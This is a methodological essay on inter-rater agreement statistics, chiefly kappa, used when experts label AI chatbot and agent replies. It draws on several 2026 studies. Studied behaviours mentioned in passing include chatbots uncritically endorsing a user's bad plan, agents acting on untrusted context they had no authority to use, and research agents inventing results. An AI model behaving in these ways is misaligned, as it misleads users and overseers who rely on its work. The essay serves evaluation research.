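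Two experts can agree because both are right, which has a probability of a². They can also agree because both make the same mistake. Both are wrong with probability (1 − a)², and they then pick the same wrong category one time in q − 1. This gives

Aₒ = a² + (1 − a)² / (q − 1)

Chance agreement is Aₑ = 1/q. Putting both into the formula for kappa and simplifying gives

κ = [(qa − 1) / (q − 1)]²

The part inside the square brackets is one expert's accuracy, corrected for guessing. It is zero for an expert who guesses and one for an expert who is always right. Kappa is the square of this because agreement depends on the accuracy of two experts. With four categories, an expert who is right 78% of the time is 71% of the way from guessing to always being right, so kappa is 0.71², or about 0.5.

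Solving for accuracy gives a = [1 + (q − 1)√κ] / q.

| Kappa | Accuracy with two categories | With four | With six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 72% | 59% | 54% |
| 0.4 | 82% | 72% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 78% | 76% |
| 0.6 | 89% | 83% | 81% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 92% | 91% |

With four categories, a kappa in Landis and Koch's "moderate" band corresponds to experts who are right between 73% and 83% of the time. Krippendorff's two limits correspond to experts who are right 86% and 92% of the time.

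The number of categories also affects kappa. Experts who are right 85% of the time would have a kappa of 0.49 with two categories and 0.69 with ten. The label would change from "moderate" to "substantial" although the experts were no more accurate.

The model predicts recovery rates quite well on the two data sets with a key. From the advisers' kappa of 0.51, it predicts a rate of 79%, and the actual rate was 78%. For the nine clinicians who sorted replies into six beliefs, it predicts 82% from a kappa of 0.619, and the actual rate was 79.5%. The clinicians' errors clustered on certain replies, which probably explains at least part of the difference.

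Shared errors are the most serious problem for the model, because they raise kappa without making anyone more accurate. Without an answer key, the implied accuracy is a guess based on the assumption that the experts don't make the same mistakes.

Errors that all go to one neighbouring category have a milder effect. If experts are right 78% of the time and every mistake about a category goes to the same neighbour, they repeat one another's mistakes more often, and kappa rises from 0.50 to 0.54. With two categories, a kappa of 0.5 fits experts who are right 85% of the time, but it fits equally well if they are wrong 85% of the time, perhaps because the form swapped the two definitions.

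The model also assumes that each item has one right answer. If a reply both hedges and corrects, the experts' accuracy score partly measures how often they happen to prefer the label in the answer key.

### A "substantial" kappa with two useless categories

Average accuracy can also hide large differences between categories. Suppose four categories are equally common, and the advisers always recognise uncritical agreement and refusal but can't tell hedging from correction, so they choose between those two labels at random.

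They agree on every reply in the first two categories and on half of the replies in the others, so observed agreement is 75%. Chance agreement is 25%, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.67. That is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale and at Krippendorff's lower limit. Yet when a reply is labelled "hedges" or "corrects", the label gives no information about which of the two it does.

Adding more easy categories would raise kappa further without helping a study that needs to distinguish hedging from correction. If the researchers included two more that everybody recognises, such as replies in the wrong language and replies that stop mid-sentence, kappa would rise to 0.80.

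With the original four categories, the kappas for single categories are 1 for uncritical agreement and refusal but only 0.33 for hedging and correction. Even 0.33 overstates how well the advisers distinguish hedging from correction, because it also reflects their ability to tell those replies from the other two kinds. If researchers calculated kappa only for the replies that hedge or correct, it would be zero.

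### The prevalence effect

Under the model, all categories are equally common. When one category takes most of the items, kappa falls even if the experts agree just as often, which is called the prevalence effect.

Jarmak gives an example in which two graders pass or fail 100 outputs. Both pass 85 of them, both fail five, and they disagree about ten, so raw agreement is 90%. Each grader passes 90 outputs, so chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each grader had passed only half the outputs and they had still disagreed about ten, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80.

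This is reasonable, though it can seem unfair to the graders. When one of them failed an output, the other agreed only five times out of ten. Most of their 90% agreement came from outputs that both considered fine, and agreement on those is of little use in a study of defects.

The same experts can also get very different kappas from different samples. Suppose each expert has a 95% chance of labelling a reply correctly, whether or not it is a refusal, and their errors are independent.

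| Refusals per 100 replies | Raw agreement | Kappa | "Refusal" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90.5% | 0.81 | 95% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 0.61 | 68% |
| 5 | 90.5% | 0.45 | 50% |
| 1 | 90.5% | 0.14 | 16% |

A kappa of 0.14 would correctly indicate that most of the advisers' "refusal" labels were false alarms, because a 5% error rate on 99 ordinary replies produces more of these labels than one real refusal does. It wouldn't show that the advisers misunderstood the definition, since their skill is the same in every row.

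### Two studies with lopsided labels

Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 37 raters, who were not domain experts, through a crowdsourcing platform and obtained three yes/no ratings for each of 924 chatbot messages. Agreement was highest, at 95.6%, on whether a message referred explicitly to a friendship or romance with the user, but alpha for that behaviour was 0.10.

If the 95.6% counts agreeing pairs, these figures imply that the raters answered "yes" only about 2.5% of the time, and that when one rater saw such a reference, another agreed about one time in eight. Ibrahim and colleagues had included extra messages with rare behaviours, but this behaviour was evidently still too rare to test properly.

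They explain their low alphas partly by such imbalances, but this explanation doesn't fit every behaviour. For empathy, alpha was 0.11 and raw agreement only 55.6%, which implies that the raters answered "yes" about half of the time, so there was no imbalance. The raters agreed little more often than they would have by chance, most likely because they had different ideas of what empathy in a chatbot looks like. The percentages of agreement therefore show that two nearly identical alphas had quite different causes.

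An expert panel produced an even wider spread of results. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training*, tested a system in which medical students interview an AI-simulated patient. Three clinical experts annotated 207 sessions containing 2,350 messages from students and 2,350 from the simulated patient.

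| Question for the experts | Fleiss' kappa | How the labels were distributed |
|---|---|---|
| What is the student doing in this message? (eight categories) | 0.84 | 62% in the largest category |
| Does the student need help from a tutor? | 0.56 | 24.1% yes |
| Does the patient reveal information gradually enough? | 0.31 | 99.3% yes |
| Does the patient keep to the script? | About 0 | At least 99.8% yes |

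These kappas are not a sound basis for ranking the four definitions. A failure rate of 0.7% is about 16 messages, and one of 0.2% is about five. The last two kappas therefore depend on a few cases, and one or two more shared judgements about a broken script could have changed the result noticeably. Yang and colleagues call the kappa for keeping to the script "degenerate", and use Landis and Koch's labels only as "qualitative references".

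Nearly all the experts said the simulated patient rarely went wrong, which is decent evidence that it rarely did. But we can infer little from their answers about whether they would recognise a breach. To test that, the researchers would need to show them messages that deliberately broke the script.

An uneven distribution of labels does not always lead to a low kappa. The students asked about the current illness in 62% of their messages, yet kappa for message type was 0.84. Researchers who blame prevalence for a low kappa should therefore show that the labels were uneven enough to explain it.

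### When every label is the same

If all the experts give every item the same label, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 100%. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, so kappa is undefined. In Jarmak's example, two graders pass everything. They may have read carefully and found no defects or clicked "pass" without reading, and there is no way to tell which from the labels.

Kappa can't be calculated if every label is the same, and a single dissenting label makes it calculable but hardly more informative. If five advisers labelled 48 replies and 239 of the 240 labels were the same, kappa would be −0.004, slightly worse than chance. In both cases, the report should give the counts and state that the sample was too uniform to estimate kappa.

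### Should researchers use a different measure?

Some statisticians conclude from such cases that kappa is defective. In *Comparing Agreement Indices to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability*, Torsiello, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) had three raters check dairy goats on three Alpine pastures for lopsided udders. On the first pasture, with 44 goats, pairs of raters agreed 86% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was negative, while Gwet's AC1 was 0.84. The researchers found kappa inappropriate for three raters and recommended AC1 and similar measures, whose values were closer to the raw agreement.

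The published figures imply that all three raters agreed on 35 goats and that a single rater dissented on each of the other nine, always in the same direction. Presumably one rater saw a lopsided udder and the other two didn't. No two raters called the same goat's udder lopsided. As with the two experts who agreed on no refusals, the negative kappa is more informative than the high AC1.

Closeness to raw agreement is also a strange test for a measure that is supposed to correct raw agreement, because a measure that made no correction would match it exactly. AC1 makes almost no correction when one category dominates. If every expert gave every item the same label, AC1 would be 1, even if nobody had read the items.

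The critics are right that a low kappa doesn't prove that a definition is bad. The same raters, with the same training, had kappas of about 0.5 and 0.7 on the other two pastures. A reader who saw only the first result might have rejected a usable definition.

The best defence of kappa is that it measures how well the labels distinguish items from one another. If nearly all the items are alike, the data can't show this, and a low or unstable kappa correctly reflects that. Adding more cases of the rare category would address the shortage of informative cases, whereas switching to a measure that gives a higher number would hide it.

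Raw agreement should still appear next to kappa. It measures something different that may matter more in practice, such as how often two inspectors would give the same verdict on an ordinary farm. For a rare category, it helps to add how often a second expert chose it when the first did. Also reporting AC1 does little harm, but in the lopsided samples for which people recommend it, it adds almost no information beyond raw agreement.

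### Reading "kappa = 0.5, five experts"

Suppose a paper reports only that five experts labelled an AI system's replies with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.5. It makes sense to check the rest of the paper in roughly this order:

1. **The spread of the labels.** A kappa of 0.5 corresponds to 62.5% raw agreement with four equally common categories, 75% with two, and 95% with a yes/no category that experts apply to one item in twenty. In the last case, a few items may have determined the result.
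2. **How the experts worked.** Kappa will be too high if they discussed the items, helped to write the definitions or labelled a set from which the researchers had removed disputed cases.
3. **The separate categories.** Four mediocre categories and a mixture of excellent and useless ones can both produce 0.5. If the paper has no kappas for single categories, a table of which labels the experts confused will do.
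4. **The match with the key.** With four balanced categories, a recovery rate near 78% is what independent errors would produce. A rate of 50% would suggest that the experts share a reading of the items that the researchers didn't intend.
5. **The interval.** It should cover the choice of experts as well as items if the paper makes claims about other experts.
6. **The use of the labels.** If a single expert labels each remaining reply, the simple model implies that real differences between chatbots will shrink by a factor of √κ, or 0.71. A true gap of ten percentage points in how often two chatbots agree uncritically would appear as about seven. That may be fine for finding large differences, but about one label in five would be wrong, which is too many for deciding whether any particular reply was harmful.

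The word "moderate" can come last, because by then it adds nothing.

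## Finding out why experts disagree and revising the categories

The right response to a moderate kappa depends on why the experts disagreed. Rewriting the definition of hedging would waste effort if one of the five advisers rushed, and replacing an adviser would achieve little if the definition is vague. Researchers can often narrow down the cause from the labels if they recorded who gave each one and when, and asked every expert to label some replies twice. There are four main causes, and the table splits rater error into carelessness and drift because the remedies differ.

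| Cause | Pattern in the labels | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Careless rater | One expert disagrees with everyone, even on replies the others find easy, and contradicts their own earlier labels | Ask what went wrong, and report results with and without that expert |
| Drifting rater | One expert's labels change over time, usually in one direction | Have the expert relabel the early replies blind and in a new order |
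| Ambiguous items | Most disagreements fall on a few replies, and experts change their minds about the same ones | Rewrite those replies or supply the missing context |
| Overlapping categories | One pair of categories accounts for most disagreements, across many replies and in both directions | Write a rule for the boundary, or merge the pair |
| Different standards | Each expert is consistent, but two experts nearly always disagree in the same direction | Ask for reasons, split the question, and report the standards separately |

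Overlapping categories and different standards are easy to confuse, because both produce many disagreements about the same two labels. Suppose two advisers disagree on ten replies, and each time one chooses "hedges" and the other chooses "uncritical agreement". If each chose "hedges" about half the time, neither has a stricter standard, and the boundary is probably unclear to both. If one chose "hedges" nine times, that adviser probably accepts a weaker caveat as hedging. Ten coin tosses would split at least that unevenly only about 2% of the time. But a panel of five has ten pairs of advisers to check, so one such split could still be luck.

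The same check works on the ten invented replies. In one of the two panels that fit the counts, adviser E was in the minority on all seven disputed replies. E chose "hedges" on four replies where most of the panel did not, and rejected it on the three where most of the panel did. If E had only used a stricter or looser standard for hedging, E would have differed from the majority in one direction only, so E more likely misunderstood the categories or wasn't paying attention.

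### Carelessness and drift

In the example design, each of the five advisers labels the same eight replies twice, which gives 40 repeat labels. Suppose advisers agree with one another 65% of the time on those replies. If they match their own earlier labels 38 times out of 40, most of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people. If they match them only 26 times (65%), they disagree with themselves as often as with their colleagues, and there is no sign of stable differences.

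In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) found drift in their own labelling. They studied people who played Connect Four or Othello with an AI assistant and then without it. A panel of three AI models labelled what the players did in each message, such as thinking aloud or asking for the solution, and one of the researchers labelled 150 messages as a check.

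The researcher's threshold for "thinking aloud" shifted after a pause partway through the labelling. Kappa between the researcher and the models was 0.40 on the first 65 messages and 0.67 on the other 85. The researcher then relabelled the first 65 in a new order without seeing the earlier labels. Kappa between the two passes was 0.40 for thinking aloud, compared with 0.84 to 0.96 for every other behaviour.

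Relabelling was the right response, but it only raised kappa with the models for thinking aloud from 0.61 to 0.62 over all 150 messages. The definition was probably a bigger problem than the pause. For example, the models labelled "ok ill go for c8" as thinking aloud, but the list of definitions gives "I will go with it!" as an example of a mere acknowledgement. Li and colleagues conclude that the boundary of thinking aloud is the hardest to apply consistently, for both the models and the researcher.

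Their "metacomments" category, which covers remarks about the conversation itself or the player's own confusion, shows the opposite pattern. The researcher applied it consistently, with a kappa of at least 0.84 between the two passes, but kappa with the models was only 0.47. The researcher found 21 metacomments and the models found ten. That looks like a stable difference in how broadly each applied the category, though with so few cases the confidence interval for the kappa of 0.47 runs from 0.21 to 0.68. Someone has to decide how broad the category should be, whereas a clearer rule might make the researcher more consistent about thinking aloud.

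Excluding raters who seem careless can remove good labels. For *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) asked three computer-science students to label 156 scenarios according to whether an AI agent should act on the user's instruction, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The students also rated their confidence in each label from 1 to 5. One of them gave a 5 on every scenario but one, as someone clicking through the form might. Yet when the other two students agreed on a label, this student chose the same one 79.8% of the time, slightly more often than either of the others did in the same test.

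### Are the items ambiguous, or is it one category?

The three students each gave a different answer on seven of the 156 scenarios, and five of those seven had at least one "refuse" label. The students used that label 23 times in total, but it was the majority choice for only one scenario. This suggests that the problem is the category rather than the way the scenarios were written. "Refuse" covers actions that the agent should not take for reasons other than missing permission or information. A reader who thinks an action is both unauthorised and dangerous could easily choose either "refuse" or "ask for permission". AI models seem to have had similar trouble. Pochampally had two AI judges examine 146 of the models' explanations for refusing, and both judges found that 41 cited missing authorisation, which was supposed to lead to a request for permission.

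Contested items that have no label in common are better candidates for rewriting. They often leave out something the experts need. If the man with the savings plan doesn't mention whether he has a pension, one adviser may assume his retirement is at stake and another that only a small sum is. A sentence about his other assets would settle that. Researchers can fix their own test materials this way, but they shouldn't edit replies from ordinary use, because confusing replies are part of what they are sampling. If one of those replies fits two categories, a secondary label is the better way to record it.

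### What merging categories does

When experts keep confusing two categories, the quickest fix is to merge them. Merging never lowers raw agreement, because disagreements between the two categories no longer count. Kappa can rise or fall, because it equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and merging reduces both. It rises only if that ratio is higher for the merged pair than for all the categories together.

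| Categories merged in the ten-reply data | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Agrees uncritically and hedges | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Hedges and corrects | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Hedges and refuses | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Corrects and refuses | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

The advisers never confused corrections with refusals, so merging those two categories only raises chance agreement and lowers kappa. Merging uncritical agreement with hedging gives by far the highest kappa, but it puts a reply that endorses the man's plan in the same category as one that gives him a reason to doubt it, and a study of sycophancy needs that distinction.

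Merging categories may raise kappa only slightly. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI agents act on information they have no authority to use. For example, an agent emailing a contract to Alice may have a trusted directory entry for her but also an untrusted note that names someone else. Three outside annotators labelled 2,400 pieces of such context as valid, invalid, neutral or excluded. Agreement was 0.671, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.608. When the researchers merged everything except "invalid" into one category, agreement rose to 0.854, but kappa rose only to 0.626.

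The 0.671 must be the share of items on which all three annotators agreed. With four labels, chance agreement between pairs of annotators is at least 25%, so if only 67.1% of pairs had agreed, kappa could not have exceeded 0.56, which is below the reported value. If the merged figure also counts unanimous items, pairs agreed about 78% of the time before the merger and 90% after it. Chance agreement also rose, from about 44% to 74%, so kappa barely changed.

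The merged kappa is also the single-category kappa for "invalid", so 0.626 means that the experts agreed about as well on "invalid" as on the labels as a whole. It doesn't measure how well they distinguished valid from neutral context. The experiments also needed that distinction, because one of them removed valid evidence to see what the agent would do without it. Liao and colleagues report both the merged kappa and the kappa for all the labels.

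Merging categories helped more in DelegationBench. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.437 for the four responses and 0.543 when they were merged into two, acting and holding back. The 95% intervals, 0.35 to 0.52 and 0.44 to 0.64, overlap, but both come from the same scenarios, so the overlap doesn't settle whether the gain is real. The students agreed much less about why an agent should hold back. Pochampally could assess that question on 59 scenarios, and the interval for alpha runs from 0.01 to 0.42.

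The merged category hides a difference that matters in practice. It combines requests for information, such as "Which of the two files do you mean?", with requests for permission, such as "May I delete this file?" In a later experiment with AI agents, Pochampally answered every question an agent asked with a plain "yes, go ahead". The agent acted after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission, but after only a third of questions about timing or scheduling, because "yes" doesn't give it a time.

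The advisers should keep using all the categories, because researchers can merge finer labels later but can't split a category that the form never divided. If the researchers want to claim only that experts can tell when a chatbot endorses a bad plan, they can report the kappa for that category alone and say that the boundary between the neighbouring categories is less reliable.

### Three psychiatrists with three standards

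Experts who understand the categories and pay attention sometimes still disagree, because they have different ideas of what a good reply is. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, make the most detailed case that this happens with AI replies. They wrote prompts from imaginary users with problems ranging from attention difficulties to suicidal thoughts, and collected 360 replies from four language models. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the scales and discussing their differences, then each rated all 360 replies alone, without knowing which model had written them.

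The psychiatrists scored replies from 1 to 5 on eight scales instead of sorting them into categories. On every scale, including the two for harm, 5 is the best score. Because they gave numerical scores, the main measure was an intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies. It isn't directly comparable with Fleiss' kappa, because it treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, while Fleiss' kappa treats all disagreements as equal.

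| Scale | Reliability of one psychiatrist | Krippendorff's alpha | Average score from A | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
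| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

These reliabilities are very low. Even the average of the three psychiatrists' scores had a reliability of only 0.22 to 0.56. Part of the reason may be that the replies were similar, since low variation between items lowers this measure just as a lopsided sample lowers kappa. On average, individual scores were only about half a point from the panel's mean for the same reply.

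Boundaries had the worst result. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a score of 2, while A mostly gave 3, 4 or 5. The negative alpha is better explained by this difference in overall strictness than by Jafari and colleagues' interpretation that when one rater scored a reply high, others scored it low. If one person gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be close to −1, though neither had ranked any reply above another. The reliability of 0.087 is tiny but positive, so the three tended, if anything, to rank the replies in the same order.

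In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists said they had looked for different things. A's main question was "could this hurt someone?", and A passed most replies that avoided direct harm. B cared most about whether a reply would lead the user to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could drive people away. C stressed that a reply suited to one culture may be wrong for another. On boundaries, C gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while A required only that the reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

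### Should researchers preserve the disagreement?

Jafari and colleagues argue that more training or discussion would not have solved the problem. The psychiatrists had already had a practice session, and a longer one might have produced conformity instead of independent judgement. The interviews suggest that they disagreed on principle, so agreeing on one score would have required someone to give up a defensible view. There may also be no correct score to discover, since, as B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Averaging can misrepresent the psychiatrists' views, because a 4 and a 2 average to a 3, which neither person thought was right.

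They recommend that experts state their approach before they start, and that researchers publish the scores separately for each approach. They also suggest treating strong disagreement as a reason for human review. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicidal thoughts than about those on attention difficulties, where a mistake would usually matter less.

This is a persuasive argument against averaging, but the boundaries scale had a flaw that a narrower definition could have fixed. Each point on the scale combined several criteria. A score of 2 meant that the reply had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 meant that it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care where needed. Many replies presumably fitted neither description because they had no disclaimer but sensibly told the user to see a doctor. C seems to have scored these replies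 on the missing disclaimer, and A seems to have scored them on the advice.

Three yes/no questions would have separated these: whether the reply says it comes from an AI, whether it offers a diagnosis or treatment plan, and whether it recommends professional help. A and C would probably have agreed almost every time on the first, because the answer is visible in the text. They would still have disagreed about whether a chatbot must always say so, but researchers could have asked about that separately and reported it as a difference of opinion about policy. Nobody has tested this on the 360 replies, and it would not have helped equally on every scale, since empathy seems hard to split into visible facts.

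Other evidence for three coherent philosophies is weaker than it looks. Jafari and colleagues write that C saw the replies as more harmful and less adequate than the other two psychiatrists did, and take this as a sign of a unified outlook. But a 5 on the harm scales means no foreseeable harm, so C's high scores mean that C considered the replies safer than the others did, unless C read the scale backwards. No psychiatrist rated a reply twice, so the study can't show how consistent any of them were. It also had only one person per approach, so it can't separate an approach from a personal habit. B said that raters had to imagine who was receiving the reply and might imagine different people. A fuller description of the user could reduce this problem of missing context.

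When a panel sorts replies into categories, it makes sense to narrow the definitions first and then report any disagreement that remains. If the commission-paid advisers still accept a mild remark that the fee-charging ones call an endorsement, the report should give both readings and the replies on which they differ. A majority label would only reflect which kind of adviser the researchers had recruited more of.

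### Revising the categories until everyone agrees

Researchers often respond to a low kappa by discussing the disagreements, rewriting the definitions and having the same people label the same items again. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* with a list of 45 ways AI agents go wrong when doing scientific research, such as inventing results or ignoring evidence against a conclusion. Three experts labelled a sample of 50 research attempts. They then added, merged or clarified categories and repeated the labelling, and kappa reached 0.85 in the fifth round.

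That process may well have improved the definitions, but the 0.85 is a poor guide to how well other people could apply them. By the fifth round, the experts may have remembered the items and what the group decided about each. They wrote the new rules to settle those disputes, and may also have picked up unwritten rules from their discussions. The paper's account of the five rounds mentions neither new research attempts nor new experts.

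Stopping as soon as the result is good enough adds another bias, even if every round uses new items. Suppose the true kappa is 0.60 and the revisions don't change it, but each round's estimate has a standard error of 0.10. A single round has a 16% chance of producing an estimate of at least 0.70, and five rounds have a 58% chance of producing at least one.

The bias can also carry over to an AI judge. Fei and colleagues tested their judge against the experts' labels for the same 50 attempts and found a kappa of 0.75 for individual categories. The judge's instructions included nine rules drawn from earlier rounds of annotation. If some of those rules came from the 50 attempts, the judge may do less well on the other 750 attempts it labelled.

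Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, shows a more disciplined way to revise categories. Im and a colleague read 120 conversations in which an AI agent handled customers' requests, and judged whether the agent had followed company policy. They agreed on 65% of conversations, with a kappa of 0.317. Following a procedure fixed in advance, they met once and adopted a new rule that an agent counted as compliant if it corrected its own mistake before the conversation ended. They then each relabelled every conversation once, independently.

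Raw agreement rose to 74%, but kappa fell slightly, to 0.306. The first-round figures imply that one annotator had judged most conversations compliant and the other had judged most of them non-compliant. After the meeting, each judged at least 69% of conversations compliant, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%. The new rule made the annotators more similar in overall leniency but did not help them agree on which conversations broke the policy. Gwet's AC1 rose from 0.315 to 0.595, so reporting only that measure would have made the revision look like a success.

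Im kept the original labels, published written reasons for every dispute that the annotators later settled, and did not run further rounds to reach a target. The new rule also changed the label's meaning, because an agent that broke the policy and then made amends now passed. Anyone who revises a definition to improve agreement should check that it still describes the behaviour they set out to study.

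Researchers need both new items and new experts to confirm a revision. Suppose the five advisers decide that a caveat counts as hedging only if it gives a reason for doubting the user's own plan. If the same advisers agree when they label new replies, the rule works beyond the examples that inspired it, but they may be relying on what they said in the meeting. If five new advisers agree when they label the old replies, the written rule is clear enough for people who weren't at the meeting, but it may fit only those replies. Having new advisers label new replies tests both at once, and if they disagree, the other two combinations can help locate the problem.

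The confirmation round needs a reasonably large number of replies. If both rounds used 48 replies that varied as much as the ten invented ones, the difference between the two kappas would have a margin of error of about 0.16, before allowing for the change of experts. A fall from 0.70 to 0.50 would exceed that margin, but a fall to 0.60 would not. The extra replies are easiest to set aside at the start, before anyone on the team has seen which ones cause disagreement. The kappa from the new panel should be the main result, even if it is lower, with the earlier rounds and each version of the definitions published alongside it.
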